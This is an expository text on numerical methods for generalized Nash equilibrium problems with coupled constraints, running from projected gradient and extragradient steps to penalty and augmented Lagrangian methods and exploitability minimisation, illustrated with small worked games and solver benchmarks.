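These methods find only variational equilibria. On the shared link, they return $(\tfrac34, \tfrac14)$ and miss the rest of the segment from $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ to $(1, 0)$. A planner who prefers another point can apply Rosen's weights to the players' costs before running the method.

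### Projected gradient steps

Let $F(x)$ again list the gradient of each player's cost in that player's own strategy. In each round, every player takes a short step that lowers its own cost, and the algorithm then moves the resulting profile to the nearest point of $C$:

$$x^{k+1} = P_C\big(x^k - \gamma F(x^k)\big).$$

Here $P_C$ is the projection onto $C$ and $\gamma$ is the step size. The point of $C$ nearest to $z$ is the $x$ in $C$ with $(z-x)^\top(y-x) \le 0$ for every $y$ in $C$. The step leaves $x$ unchanged exactly when this condition holds for $z = x - \gamma F(x)$, which simplifies to $F(x)^\top(y-x) \ge 0$ for every $y$ in $C$. The profiles that satisfy this inequality are the variational equilibria.

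On the link, $F(x) = (2x_1 - 2,\ 2x_2 - 1)$. If the total exceeds 1, the projection subtracts half of the excess from each player. With $\gamma = \tfrac14$ and a start at $(0,0)$, the first rounds are:

| Round | After the gradient step | After the projection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1/2, 1/4) | (1/2, 1/4) |
| 2 | (3/4, 3/8) | (11/16, 5/16) |
| 3 | (27/32, 13/32) | (23/32, 9/32) |

From round 2 on, each round halves the distance to $(\tfrac34, \tfrac14)$. In round 3 player 2 loses $\tfrac1{32}$ of a unit even though it wants more, so the procedure is a way to compute an equilibrium, not a model of how selfish players would reach one.

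Convergence is guaranteed if $F$ is strongly monotone, which means that $(F(x)-F(y))^\top(x-y) \ge \mu\|x-y\|^2$ for some $\mu > 0$, and if $\|F(x)-F(y)\| \le L\|x-y\|$ for some $L$. Projecting two points never moves them further apart, so

$$\|x^{k+1} - x^*\|^2 \le (1 - 2\gamma\mu + \gamma^2L^2)\,\|x^k - x^*\|^2.$$

The factor is below 1 when $0 < \gamma < 2\mu/L^2$, the range Facchinei and Kanzow give. On the link $\mu = L = 2$, so any step size below 1 works, and $\gamma = \tfrac12$ reaches the equilibrium in one round. At $\gamma = 1$ the method fails because it moves from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ and then alternates forever between $(1,0)$ and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, the two ends of the segment of equilibria.

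### Extragradient steps

If a game is monotone but not strongly monotone, projected gradient steps may fail to converge at any step size. Suppose player 1 minimises $x_1x_2$ and player 2 minimises $-x_1x_2$, where both may choose any real numbers with $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$. Then $F(x) = (x_2, -x_1)$, and the only variational equilibrium is $(0,0)$. From $(0.4, 0)$, a step of size $\tfrac12$ leads to $(0.4, 0.2)$, which is further from the equilibrium. Every gradient step is at right angles to the direction of the equilibrium, so it ends further away, at least until the constraint binds.

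Korpelevich's extragradient method, from 1976, takes a trial step first and then uses the gradient at the trial point:

$$y^k = P_C\big(x^k - \gamma F(x^k)\big), \qquad x^{k+1} = P_C\big(x^k - \gamma F(y^k)\big).$$

In the example, the trial point is $(0.4, 0.2)$, where $F = (0.2, -0.4)$. The real step therefore goes from $(0.4, 0)$ to $(0.3, 0.2)$, and the distance to the equilibrium falls from 0.4 to 0.36. The method converges for every monotone $F$ if a variational equilibrium exists and $\gamma$ is below $1/L$. Each round requires two projections instead of one.

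### A common price instead of a projection

Projecting onto $C$ requires someone to see the whole profile. A common price lets the players act separately. If each unit of the link's capacity costs $\lambda$, the players ask for

$$x_1 = 1 - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}, \qquad x_2 = \tfrac12 - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}.$$

Total demand is $\tfrac32 - \lambda$, which equals the capacity at $\lambda = \tfrac12$. An operator who doesn't know the costs can find this price by raising the price in proportion to the excess demand. If it starts at zero and adds half the excess each time, the price goes through $0, \tfrac14, \tfrac38, \tfrac7{16}$ and approaches $\tfrac12$, while demand falls through $\tfrac32, \tfrac54, \tfrac98, \tfrac{17}{16}$ towards 1. Demand therefore exceeds the capacity in every round, which matters if the players use the link while the algorithm runs. Projection avoids this problem by keeping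 every round feasible.

Tatarenko and Kamgarpour (2018), in *Learning Generalized Nash Equilibria in a Class of Convex Games*, treat the price as the strategy of a fictitious extra player who gains $\lambda g(x)$, the price times the violation. The enlarged game has no shared constraint, since the extra player only has to keep $\lambda \ge 0$. It is therefore an ordinary Nash equilibrium problem, and one can solve it with small gradient steps for everyone:

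$$x_i \leftarrow x_i - \gamma\big(\nabla_{x_i}\theta_i(x) + \lambda\nabla_{x_i}g(x)\big), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \gamma g(x)\}.$$

The enlarged game is never strongly monotone, even if the original game is, because the extra player's payoff is linear in the price $\lambda$. Extragradient and other methods that need monotonicity but not strong monotonicity still apply when the constraints are linear. With nonlinear constraints, the term $\lambda\nabla g(x)$ changes with $x$ at a rate proportional to $\lambda$, which has no upper limit, so no fixed step size is safe for all prices. The usual remedy is to adapt the step size during the run, which requires central coordination.

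### When players see only their neighbours

How much the players must communicate depends on who can observe the violation. If a coordinator measures total use, it only has to broadcast the price. If every player can observe the excess, for instance as delay on the link, each can update its own copy of the price, and no messages are needed.

Otherwise the players have to work out the total by talking to their neighbours. One standard scheme gives each player a nominal share $b_i$ of the capacity. Player $i$ keeps its own price $\lambda_i$ and an estimate $s_i$ of the average excess, which starts at the player's own excess $e_i = x_i - b_i$. While the constraint binds, each round has two updates:

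$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \sum_j w_{ij}\lambda_j + \alpha s_i, \qquad s_i \leftarrow \sum_j w_{ij}s_j + (\text{change in } e_i).$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ are zero for players who are not neighbours, and they sum to 1 over each row and each column. Averaging pulls the prices together. It also leaves the sum of the estimates unchanged, so this sum always equals the true excess. The prices can therefore settle only when total use equals the capacity. The nominal shares have no effect on the final allocation. Each player sends two numbers per constraint and reveals neither its cost function nor its strategy.

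Exchanging and averaging price estimates with neighbours is enough only if each player's cost depends on its own strategy alone. A player whose cost depends on everyone's strategies has to estimate all of them and exchange and average those estimates too, which can make the messages long. *A Hierarchical Variational Inequality Approach to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking* includes a test game in which five players choose 20 numbers each under 300 linear constraints. In a price-based method, each player has to agree with its neighbours on 100 strategy values and 300 prices.

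### The Nikaido-Isoda function

Another family of methods measures how far a profile is from equilibrium and tries to reduce that distance to zero. The Nikaido-Isoda function adds up what the players would save if each switched alone from $x_i$ to $y_i$:

$$\Psi(x,y) = \sum_i \big[\theta_i(x_i, x_{-i}) - \theta_i(y_i, x_{-i})\big].$$

Let $V(x)$ be the largest value of $\Psi(x,y)$ over all $y$ in $C$. In a jointly convex game, $V$ is never negative on $C$, and it is zero exactly at the variational equilibria. On the link, the best $y$ is always $(\tfrac34,\tfrac14)$, so

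$$V(x) = (x_1-1)^2 + (x_2-\tfrac12)^2 - \tfrac18.$$

At $(0.7, 0.3)$ this maximum is 0.005, even though the profile is a generalized Nash equilibrium. Restricting each $y_i$ to the strategies feasible against $x_{-i}$ makes the maximum zero, which shows that the profile is an equilibrium. But the set of allowed $y$ then changes with $x$, so the calculation is much harder to use in an algorithm.

The relaxation method moves part of the way from the current profile to the best $y$:

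$$x^{k+1} = (1-t_k)\,x^k + t_k\,y(x^k).$$

Players who move all the way to their best responses in each round can overshoot the equilibrium. Suppose four firms sell a good at a price of 10 minus their total output, have no costs, and may not produce more than 20 in total. In equilibrium, each firm produces 2. If all four start at 1 and move all the way, each firm's output goes to 3.5, then 0, then 5, and then alternates between 0 and 5. If they move halfway, each firm's output goes to 2.25, then 1.94, then 2.02, and its distance from the equilibrium shrinks by a factor of four each round.

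Convergence proofs assume either that $t_k$ shrinks to zero slowly enough that the steps add up to infinity, or that each $t_k$ is chosen to minimise $V$. They also require $y(x)$ to be unique and continuous. Facchinei and Kanzow point out that, together, the conditions imply that $F$ is strictly monotone, so in theory the method covers no more games than projection does. Each round also requires solving an optimisation problem. The method's advantage is that it doesn't need differentiable cost functions.

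One can also minimise $V$ directly. Since $V$ may have kinks, one usually subtracts $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|x-y\|^2$ from $\Psi$ before maximising over $y$. This makes the maximising $y$ unique and $V$ smooth if the costs are, without changing the zeros of $V$. Taking the difference of two such functions with different values of $\gamma$ removes the constraint from the minimisation. The variational equilibria are then exactly the points in the whole space where the difference is zero, its lowest possible value. A standard minimisation algorithm can still get stuck at a local minimum above zero, and little is known about the games in which this cannot happen.

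### Pollution in a river basin

The standard test for relaxation methods is a game in which three producers, such as pulp mills, pollute the same river. *Relaxation algorithms to find Nash equilibria* (2000) tested the rule that picks the best step size on this game and reported fast convergence for a wide range of parameters. Krawczyk solved the game in *Coupled constraint Nash equilibria in environmental games* by combining Rosen's normalized equilibrium with the Nikaido-Isoda function.

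In the usual version, the mills sell their output at a price of $3 - 0.01(x_1+x_2+x_3)$. Two stations downstream measure pollution, which may not exceed 100 at either. Only the limit at the first station binds in equilibrium.

| | Cost per unit of output | Pollution per unit at station 1 | Output without limits | Output at the variational equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mill 1** | $0.10 + 0.01x_1$ | 3.25 | 55.4 | 21.1 |
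| **Mill 2** | $0.12 + 0.05x_2$ | 1.25 | 14.9 | 16.0 |
| **Mill 3** | $0.15 + 0.01x_3$ | 4.125 | 53.7 | 2.7 |

Without limits, pollution at the first station would be 420. The common multiplier is 0.574 per unit of pollution, which corresponds to taxes of 1.87, 0.72 and 2.37 per unit of output on the three mills. Mill 3, the dirtiest, almost shuts down. Mill 2 produces slightly more than before because the others' cuts raise the market price, and its profit before any tax rises from 13.3 to 26.9. A regulator who charges these taxes doesn't have to assign quotas. Krawczyk gives the same reason for studying such games more generally, including those with limits on power lines and internet buffers.

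The relaxation method solves this game easily. If the mills start at zero and move all the way to the best $y$ each time, the first three rounds give (19.3, 17.2, 3.8), (20.7, 16.1, 3.0) and (21.0, 16.0, 2.8).

### Following the equilibrium through a changing game

When costs are quadratic and constraints linear, $F(x) = Cx + c$ for some matrix $C$, and the permitted profiles are those satisfying $Ax \le b$. If we knew which constraints bind, the equilibrium and its multipliers would solve a system of linear equations. Finding the binding constraints is difficult because there are so many possible combinations.

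*A Parametric Active-Set Algorithm for Solving Monotone Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (Bemporad and Tatarenko, 2026) starts from an easy game and gradually changes it into the target game. At $t=0$ the linear terms $c$ are zero and every limit is positive, so the equilibrium is $x = 0$ and no constraint binds. As $t$ increases to 1, the equilibrium moves in straight lines, changing direction only when a new constraint starts to bind or a multiplier falls to zero. The algorithm can calculate exactly when these changes happen.

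On the link we can keep the capacity at 1 and let the players' ideal points grow as $t$ and $\tfrac t2$. At first both players get what they want, so the equilibrium is $(t, \tfrac t2)$. At $t = \tfrac23$ it reaches $(\tfrac23, \tfrac13)$ and the link is full. From then on the equilibrium is

$$\Big(\frac{2+t}{4},\ \frac{2-t}{4}\Big), \qquad \lambda = \frac{3t-2}{2},$$

which gives $(\tfrac34,\tfrac14)$ and $\lambda = \tfrac12$ at $t=1$.

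Earlier algorithms of this kind solved quadratic optimisation problems, in which $C$ is symmetric. In a game, $C$ is usually not symmetric, because players affect one another differently. Bemporad and Tatarenko prove that the method still works if the game is strongly monotone. If there are no ties, the method ends after finitely many steps with either the exact variational equilibrium or proof that no profile satisfies the constraints. A small change in the starting game usually removes ties. The worst-case bound on the number of steps is exponential.

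The solver, gPAQ, stayed far below that bound on random strongly monotone games. With 200 players and 600 shared inequalities, 66 of them binding, it took 67 steps on average, about one for each binding constraint. The table gives mean times in milliseconds for games with two variables per player. DR-DAQP is a recent splitting method, operator extrapolation is related to extragradient and needs one projection per round, and Lemke's method is a classical pivoting algorithm.

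| Players | gPAQ | DR-DAQP | Operator extrapolation | Lemke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.075 | 0.143 |
| 20 | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.603 | 0.483 |
| 200 | 27.7 | 70.8 | 77.4 | 371.8 |

Lemke's times cover only the games it solved, which at 200 players were 3 out of 20. gPAQ takes almost 1,000 times as long with 200 players as with 20, as expected for an algorithm that must factor a matrix with ten times as many rows and columns.

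For games that are monotone but not strongly monotone, Bemporad and Tatarenko add a small penalty to each player's cost function for moving away from its previous strategy. This makes the game strongly monotone, and repeating the calculation with the new strategies leads to an equilibrium of the original game. Three or four repetitions were enough on average. With 200 players, the method took 30 milliseconds, compared with 192 for the extragradient method.

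Speed matters most in control, where a computer may have to solve a new game at every sampling instant. For two controllers that share a system and plan 30 steps ahead, with 722 constraints, gPAQ took 1.5 milliseconds and operator extrapolation took 130 milliseconds. A companion method, gPAN, handles costs that aren't quadratic by repeatedly replacing $F$ with its linear approximation. In a game with ten players, it took 0.7 milliseconds, while a general least-squares solver took 59 milliseconds. Both gPAQ and gPAN require linear constraints.

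### Nonlinear shared constraints

When the shared constraints are nonlinear, each projection onto $C$ is an optimisation problem in itself, and prices lose their safe step size. The hierarchical approach, also from November 2026, avoids both. It starts from a smooth measure of violation, such as $P(x) = \tfrac12\sum_j \max\{0, g_j(x)\}^2$, and updates

$$x^{t+1} = P_K\big(x^t - \gamma\nabla P(x^t) - \eta\,\varepsilon_t F(x^t)\big),$$

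where $K$ contains only the players' own-strategy constraints, which are usually easy to project onto. The first gradient pushes the profile towards the permitted set, and the second lowers the players' costs. The weight $\varepsilon_t$ shrinks to zero, so the constraints eventually dominate.

The link shows why this leads to the variational equilibrium. If the cost term had a fixed weight $\tau$ relative to the violation term, the profile would settle where total use exceeds the capacity by

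$$v = \frac{\tau}{2(1+\tau)}.$$

Each player would then behave as if it faced a price of $v/\tau$ per unit. With $\tau = 0.1$, the overshoot $v$ is 0.045 and the implied price is 0.45. As $\tau$ shrinks, the overshoot vanishes and the price approaches $\tfrac12$. The implied price is the same for all players, although the algorithm never computes it.

The method is slow in theory. For strongly monotone games that satisfy the Slater condition, the squared distance to the equilibrium after $t$ rounds is of order $1/t^{2/3}$, so reducing the distance tenfold takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. The order improves to $1/t$ if the distance to the permitted set is at most a fixed multiple of the violation everywhere, and a tenfold reduction then takes about 100 times as many rounds. This condition holds, for example, if the constraints are linear and the players' own sets are polyhedra, or if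 the players' own sets are bounded and the Slater condition holds. The faster rate also requires $\varepsilon_t$ to fall like $1/t$ from a large enough initial value. In the experiments, $\varepsilon_t$ falls like $1/t^{2/3}$, so only the slower rate is guaranteed.

Each round takes little computing time, however. In a test with ten players, 30 variables and 500 nonlinear constraints, the method got closer to the equilibrium than two other methods given the same computing time. One was operator extrapolation, which had to project onto the nonlinear set in every round, and the other was a price-based method that had to update 530 numbers.

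In a version for networks, neighbours exchange only their estimates of the joint profile. It has a convergence guarantee of order $1/t$ when each player's own strategy set is bounded. In the game with 100 strategies and 300 linear constraints, each message contains 100 numbers and no prices, but every player has to know the formulas for all the shared constraints. This version was faster than two price-based versions when the five players were connected in a chain, where agreement on 300 prices spreads slowly. The theoretical limit on one of the price-based method's step sizes was so small that the experimenters multiplied it by a million, and the method's convergence guarantee no longer applied.

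### Where monotonicity fails

All these guarantees depend on monotonicity or something close to it. Convex costs aren't enough, because monotonicity also restricts how the players affect one another. When $F$ is differentiable, it is monotone exactly when the symmetric part of its matrix of derivatives has no negative eigenvalue. The diagonal blocks of this matrix describe each player's effect on its own marginal cost, and the other blocks describe effects across players. Roughly, the diagonal blocks have to outweigh the others. Some projection methods need only $F(y)^\top(y - x^*) \ge 0$ for every $y$ in $C$ and every solution $x^*$. This condition is weaker but hard to check without knowing the solutions.

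Monotonicity also depends on the units of the costs. Suppose player 1's cost is $\tfrac12x_1^2 + 3x_1x_2$ and player 2's is $\tfrac12x_2^2$. This game isn't monotone, but it becomes strongly monotone if we multiply player 2's cost by 3. Rescaling is harmless without a shared constraint, but if a shared constraint binds, the algorithm applied to the rescaled game finds the equilibrium for Rosen's weights of 1 and 3, which is generally not the variational equilibrium of the original game.

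For mixed strategies over finitely many actions, monotonicity is even more restrictive. Each player's expected cost is linear in its own probabilities, so the diagonal blocks are zero. With two players, $F$ is then monotone only if the effects across players cancel exactly, as they do in a zero-sum game.

Even the Prisoner's Dilemma is not monotone. A player gains $2 - q$ by defecting, where $q$ is the probability that the other defects, so $F(q_1,q_2) = (q_2 - 2,\ q_1 - 2)$. For two profiles that differ by $(d_1, d_2)$, the expression in the definition of monotonicity is $2d_1d_2$, which is negative whenever one player defects more and the other less. Rescaling the payoffs doesn't change the sign.

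Suppose the two players' probabilities of defecting may not add up to more than 1. Every pair that adds up to exactly 1 is a generalized Nash equilibrium, but only $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are variational. From $(0.6, 0.4)$, a projected gradient step of size $\tfrac14$ leads to $(0.625, 0.375)$. Each further step widens the gap by a quarter until, after eight steps in total, player 1 always defects and player 2 always cooperates. Starting at $(0.4, 0.6)$ reverses the roles. The algorithm still finds an equilibrium in this game, but the starting point determines which player gets a payoff of 5 and which gets 0, and the algorithm reaches the equal split only if the players start with equal probabilities.

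## Algorithms for general coupled constraints

The projection and price methods of the previous section require one fixed convex set of permitted profiles. Player-specific constraints don't provide one, and some shared constraints define a set that isn't convex. In 2007, Facchinei and Kanzow found hardly any methods for such games that were proven to converge from distant starting points under reasonable assumptions. Researchers have since proposed many more methods, but the strongest guarantees still cover only special classes of games.

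### Taking turns to respond

In the simplest approach, the players take turns choosing a best response to the others' current strategies until no one changes strategy. It is popular with practitioners because it needs only a solver for one player's problem.

On the shared link, the result of starting from $(0,0)$ depends on who goes first. If player 1 goes first, it takes the whole unit, which gives $(1,0)$. If player 2 goes first, it takes $\tfrac12$ and player 1 takes the rest, which gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. These two points are the ends of the segment of equilibria.

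If both players respond simultaneously, the procedure never converges. From $(0,0)$ they jump to $(1,\tfrac12)$, which exceeds the capacity. Player 1 then cuts back to $\tfrac12$ and player 2 to 0, which leaves half the link unused, so both return to $(1,\tfrac12)$ and the cycle repeats.

If the whole sequence of profiles converges, its limit is an equilibrium, provided that payoffs and feasible sets vary continuously. Facchinei and Kanzow note that conditions guaranteeing convergence are usually unknown or extremely restrictive. Power control on broadband lines is one exception. In a simplified version with one frequency, suppose the noise on each of two lines has power 1, a quarter of the other line's power leaks in, and each signal must be at least twice as strong as noise and leakage together. The best response to a power of $p$ is then $2(1 + p/4)$. If both lines start at zero and respond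 simultaneously, their powers go through 2, 3 and 3.5 and approach 4, the equilibrium. If each signal must instead be four times as strong, the best response is $4 + p$ and the powers grow without bound, because no pair of powers satisfies both lines' requirements.

A small change also gives a guarantee for games with a shared constraint in which each player's cost depends only on its own strategy. Players move one at a time, and a penalty of $\tau$ times the squared length of the move is added to the mover's cost. A player then moves only if this lowers its original cost by at least the penalty, so the sum of all costs falls by at least that amount. If the sum is bounded below, the lengths of the moves shrink to zero. When the players' problems are convex and their feasible sets are lower semicontinuous, every limit point of the sequence is a generalized Nash equilibrium. The same argument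 works for potential games.

The order of play still affects the outcome. With $\tau = 1$, the link game ends at $(\tfrac34,\tfrac14)$ if player 1 goes first and at $(\tfrac58,\tfrac38)$ if player 2 does.

### Projecting onto a moving set

In a convex game with differentiable costs, the generalized Nash equilibria are the solutions of a quasi-variational inequality. A natural way to solve it is by projected gradient steps, in which each player takes a gradient step and then moves to the nearest point that is feasible given the others' current strategies. This also works when the constraints are player-specific, but the set each player projects onto changes as the others' strategies change.

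With the step size of $\tfrac14$ that worked for the fixed set, the players on the link move from $(0,0)$ to $(\tfrac12,\tfrac14)$ and then to $(\tfrac34,\tfrac38)$. The second step exceeds the capacity because each player assumed that the other's strategy would not change. The players then move back to $(\tfrac58,\tfrac14)$, return to $(\tfrac34,\tfrac38)$, and alternate between these two profiles forever.

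To see when the method does converge, suppose that moving the profile by a distance $d$ moves the projection of any point by at most $\alpha d$. With $\mu$ and $L$ as in the bound for a fixed set, each step multiplies the distance to an equilibrium by at most

$$\alpha + \sqrt{1 - 2\gamma\mu + \gamma^2L^2}.$$

The method therefore converges if the feasible sets move slowly enough to keep this factor below 1. On the link, each player's limit moves one for one with the other's use, so $\alpha = 1$ and the factor is never below 1. A factor below 1 implies a unique equilibrium, so this guarantee cannot cover games with a continuum of equilibria. Facchinei and Kanzow concluded that no existing method for quasi-variational inequalities was "an efficient and robust tool" for generalized games.

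### Solving everyone's optimality conditions together

Another approach collects the KKT conditions of all players into one system of equations. In a convex game that satisfies the Slater condition, its solutions give exactly the generalized Nash equilibria. The multiplier conditions $\lambda \ge 0$, $g \le 0$ and $\lambda g = 0$ are equivalent to the single equation $\min\{\lambda, -g\} = 0$. On the link, the system is

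$$2(x_1-1) + \lambda_1 = 0, \qquad 2(x_2-\tfrac12) + \lambda_2 = 0, \qquad \min\{\lambda_i,\ 1-x_1-x_2\} = 0 \ \text{ for } i = 1, 2.$$

Newton's method replaces the equations with linear approximations and solves those. But the Jacobian is singular when a shared constraint binds two players with positive multipliers, because it contains the same row twice. Suppose the current profile is $(0.6, 0.3)$, with multipliers 0.8 and 0.4. The first two equations hold, and the last two both require total use to rise by 0.1. Neither determines how to divide the increase between the players, so infinitely many Newton steps are possible. If all constraints are player-specific, no row is repeated in this way, and the Jacobian is singular only in exceptional games.

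The Levenberg-Marquardt method chooses a single step $d$ by solving

$$(J^\top J + \alpha I)\,d = -J^\top \Phi,$$

where $\Phi$ lists the errors in the equations, $J$ is the Jacobian and $\alpha = \|\Phi\|$. The term $\alpha I$ makes the matrix nonsingular and favours short steps. In the example, the first step leads to about $(0.643, 0.343)$, and later steps approach $(0.65, 0.35)$. The method thus returns an equilibrium close to its starting point, whether or not it is variational.

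Convergence is fast if the distance to the nearest solution is at most a fixed multiple of $\|\Phi\|$. This bound holds for games with quadratic costs and linear constraints, but Facchinei and Kanzow found little theory for other games. The guarantee also requires starting near a solution. From farther away, one can minimise $\|\Phi\|^2$, but the search may stop at a local minimum where the equations don't hold.

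### NashOpt

*NashOpt* (Bemporad, 2026) describes a Python library that solves the joint KKT system for games with shared constraints. For general smooth games, it uses the least-squares approach with a smoother function in place of the minimum function. The software doesn't check convexity, so the user has to confirm a solution by computing each player's best response. The search can fail even when an equilibrium exists, because the algorithm may stop at a local minimum or the equilibrium may have no multipliers.

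The library can do more when costs are quadratic and convex in each player's own strategy and the constraints are linear, $Ax \le b$. It then gives each constraint $j$ a variable $\delta_j$ that is 1 if the constraint binds and 0 if all its multipliers are zero:

$$0 \le b - Ax \le M(1-\delta), \qquad 0 \le \lambda_i \le M\delta, \qquad \delta_j \in \{0,1\}.$$

Here $M$ is a large constant. Together with the players' linear first-order conditions, this forms a mixed-integer linear programme. Mature solvers for such programmes search all combinations of binding constraints, usually without listing each one.

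For these games the KKT conditions are necessary and sufficient, so if the programme has no solution, the game has no equilibrium. This proof is valid only if $M$ is large enough. On the link, the two multipliers always add up to 1, so with $M = 0.4$ the solver would wrongly report that no equilibrium exists.

After finding an equilibrium, the solver can exclude its combination of binding constraints and search again. In a game with three players, six variables and four shared constraints, Bemporad found three equilibria this way, in 5 to 10 milliseconds each. In one, players 2 and 3 stay at their ideal points, while player 1 has to move from its ideal point $(0,0)$ to about $(11.1, 2.8)$ to satisfy a shared constraint. In the other two, player 1 stays at its ideal point and the others adjust. The search returns only one equilibrium per combination, so in the link example it would find only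 one point of the segment. But the user can give the solver an objective, and maximising $x_1$ would return $(1,0)$.

For random games with two variables per player and twice as many shared constraints as players, the integer programme was about 100 times faster than least squares. With five players, it slowed down more than a method without integer variables as the number of constraints grew to 300, because each constraint adds a yes-or-no choice. In a problem with three controllers that plan ten steps ahead, the integer programme took between 4 and 66 milliseconds per decision.

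When the costs are also linear, one can compute the whole set of equilibria. *Characterizing and Computing the Set of Nash Equilibria via Vector Optimization* compares two profiles only if they differ in a single player's strategy, and ranks them by that player's cost. The equilibria are exactly the profiles that no other profile beats. Existing software for problems with several objectives can find all of them or determine that none exist.

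For player-specific constraints, the paper uses two shared-constraint games to bound the set of equilibria from above and below. The first is the conversion described earlier, which imposes everyone's constraints on all players and can only add equilibria. The second lets players deviate to any profile that satisfies at least one player's constraints, so any of its equilibria that satisfy all the constraints are also equilibria of the original game. The two bounds can be far apart. For example, if only player 2 has to respect the link's capacity, the first game gives the whole segment as equilibria and the second gives none, while the original game's only equilibrium is $(1,0)$.

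### Charging for violations

Penalty methods drop the coupled constraints and charge players for violating them, which leaves an ordinary Nash equilibrium problem. On the link, suppose each player pays

$$r \cdot \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

If $r$ is below $\tfrac12$, the charge is too low and total use settles at $\tfrac32 - r$, above the capacity. For $r$ from $\tfrac12$ to 1, the equilibria are the profiles $(a, 1-a)$ with

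$$1 - \frac r2 \ \le\ a\ \le\ \frac{1+r}{2}.$$

An equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium of the penalised game exactly when neither player's multiplier exceeds the penalty rate $r$. At $r = \tfrac12$ only the variational equilibrium $(\tfrac34,\tfrac14)$ remains, and at $r = 1$ the penalised game has the same equilibria as the original. Different rates for the two players can select other equilibria. For example, rates of 0.6 and 0.4 leave only $(0.7, 0.3)$.

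The multipliers are unknown in advance, so the algorithm that Facchinei and Kanzow describe starts with a low penalty rate for each player. It doubles a player's rate if the player's constraint is violated and the slope of the penalty is too small compared with the slope of the player's cost. Starting from 0.1 on the link, it doubles both rates until they reach 0.8. It then returns an equilibrium with $a$ between 0.6 and 0.9, and which one depends on the solver for the penalised game. That game can be hard to solve because the penalty has a kink where the constraint binds.

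The method also applies to player-specific constraints, but a finite penalty rate isn't always enough. The standard sufficient condition is that each player can reduce all its binding and violated constraints at a positive rate by changing its own strategy. Suppose player 2 wants $x_2$ as low as possible in $[0,1]$, and player 1 minimises $(x_1-1)^2$ subject to $x_1^2 \le x_2$. The only equilibrium is $(0,0)$. If a penalty of $r$ per unit of violation is added to player 1's objective, player 1 chooses $x_1 = 1/(1+r)$, which is never zero. Getting within 0.01 of the equilibrium requires a penalty rate of at least 99.

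A quadratic penalty has no kink, but it leaves some violation at any finite rate. On the link, a charge of $\tfrac92$ times the squared excess leads to $(0.775, 0.275)$, with an excess of 0.05. Augmented Lagrangian methods remove this error by adding a multiplier $\lambda_i$, which each player pays per unit of excess on top of the quadratic charge. After each round,

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda_i + \beta g(x)\},$$

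where $g(x)$ is the excess and $\beta$ is the rate of the quadratic charge, here 9. If both multipliers start at zero, they rise to 0.45, 0.495 and 0.4995, and the excess falls tenfold each round. The limit is the variational equilibrium. If the multipliers start at 0.4 and 0, their difference never changes, and the method ends at $(0.65, 0.35)$ instead.

In *Equilibrium Computation of Generalized Nash Games*, Kim (2021) objects that convergence proofs for penalty and augmented Lagrangian methods assume bounded multipliers, which generalized games often don't have. Kim proposes a different Lagrangian that keeps the multipliers bounded and lets all players update at once, even with player-specific constraints. The method still can't reach an equilibrium that has no multiplier. In the last example, any finite $\lambda$ gives $x_1 = 1/(1+\lambda)$, which is not zero.

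### How many gradient evaluations a penalty method needs

Until recently, most convergence proofs for these methods gave no bound on how long convergence takes. *First-Order Algorithms for Nonlinear Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (Jordan, Lin and Zampetakis, 2022) gave the first general bounds. These bounds apply when groups of players share linear constraints, as when firms compete in one market and subsets of them share production capacity. They also require strategy sets that are convex, compact and easy to project onto, and a monotone vector field of cost gradients.

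They seek a profile that violates the constraints by at most $\epsilon$ and satisfies an approximate quasi-variational inequality. A quadratic penalty can achieve this only if its rate is of order $1/\epsilon$, which makes the gradients change very quickly. Extragradient steps on the penalised game would therefore need about $1/\epsilon^2$ gradient evaluations.

Jordan and colleagues use an accelerated method that treats the penalty separately, as the gradient of one convex function. If $\ell_F$ and $\ell_G$ measure how quickly the cost gradients and the penalty gradient change, the method needs a number of evaluations of order

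$$\sqrt{\frac{\ell_G}{\epsilon}} + \frac{\ell_F}{\epsilon}.$$

When $\ell_G$ is of order $1/\epsilon$, both terms are of order $1/\epsilon$. For strongly monotone games the total falls to $1/\sqrt\epsilon$, up to logarithmic factors, so ten times the accuracy requires only about three times as many evaluations. Their augmented Lagrangian method has the same bounds.

These results have little bearing on player-specific constraints. Each group's constraint involves only its members' strategies, so imposing all the constraints on everyone changes nothing, and the game is jointly convex. Goktas and Greenwald, who propose a competing method, also call these algorithms numerically unstable in practice.

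### Minimising exploitability

The exploitability of a profile is the sum of what the players could gain from their best feasible deviations. A feasible profile has zero exploitability exactly when it is a generalized Nash equilibrium, so one can search for an equilibrium by minimising exploitability.

Coupled constraints make this function hard to minimise because a small change in one player's strategy can greatly change what another could gain. Suppose player 1 wants $x_1$ as high as possible subject to $x_1^2 \le x_2$. Its best deviation is to $\sqrt{x_2}$, which would gain it $\sqrt{x_2} - x_1$. At $x_2 = 0.0001$ this gain rises at a rate of 50 per unit of $x_2$. The rate grows without bound as $x_2$ approaches zero, so no fixed step size is safe for gradient descent.

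For jointly convex games, Goktas and Greenwald avoid the problem by instead minimising $V(x)$, the largest value of the Nikaido-Isoda function over all $y$ in the fixed set $C$. As before, $V(x)$ is zero only at variational equilibria. If the Nikaido-Isoda function is convex in $x$ and concave in $y$, as in zero-sum games and some monotone games, their extragradient method reaches an $\epsilon$-equilibrium in on the order of $1/\epsilon$ rounds.

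For other smooth games, a second method improves $y$ several times for each step in $x$. It approximates a stationary point of a smoothed exploitability in on the order of $\log(1/\epsilon)/\epsilon$ rounds, but that point need not be a minimum. For example, in the Prisoner's Dilemma where the two probabilities of defecting can sum to at most 1, the unsmoothed exploitability has a stationary point at $(\tfrac34,\tfrac14)$ with a value of $\tfrac18$. This profile is a generalized Nash equilibrium but not a variational one, so a method that stopped there would not have minimized exploitability.

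### Training a network to predict equilibria

Some applications require solving many similar games quickly. A cloud platform, for example, may have to reallocate resources whenever requests change. Goktas and colleagues train a neural network, the generator, to map a description of a game to a profile. A second network, the discriminator, takes the game and the profile as input and outputs a feasible deviation for each player. The discriminator is trained to maximise the players' total gain from these deviations, averaged over a collection of games, and the generator is trained to minimise it. The discriminator replaces a separate optimisation of the deviations for every game and profile.

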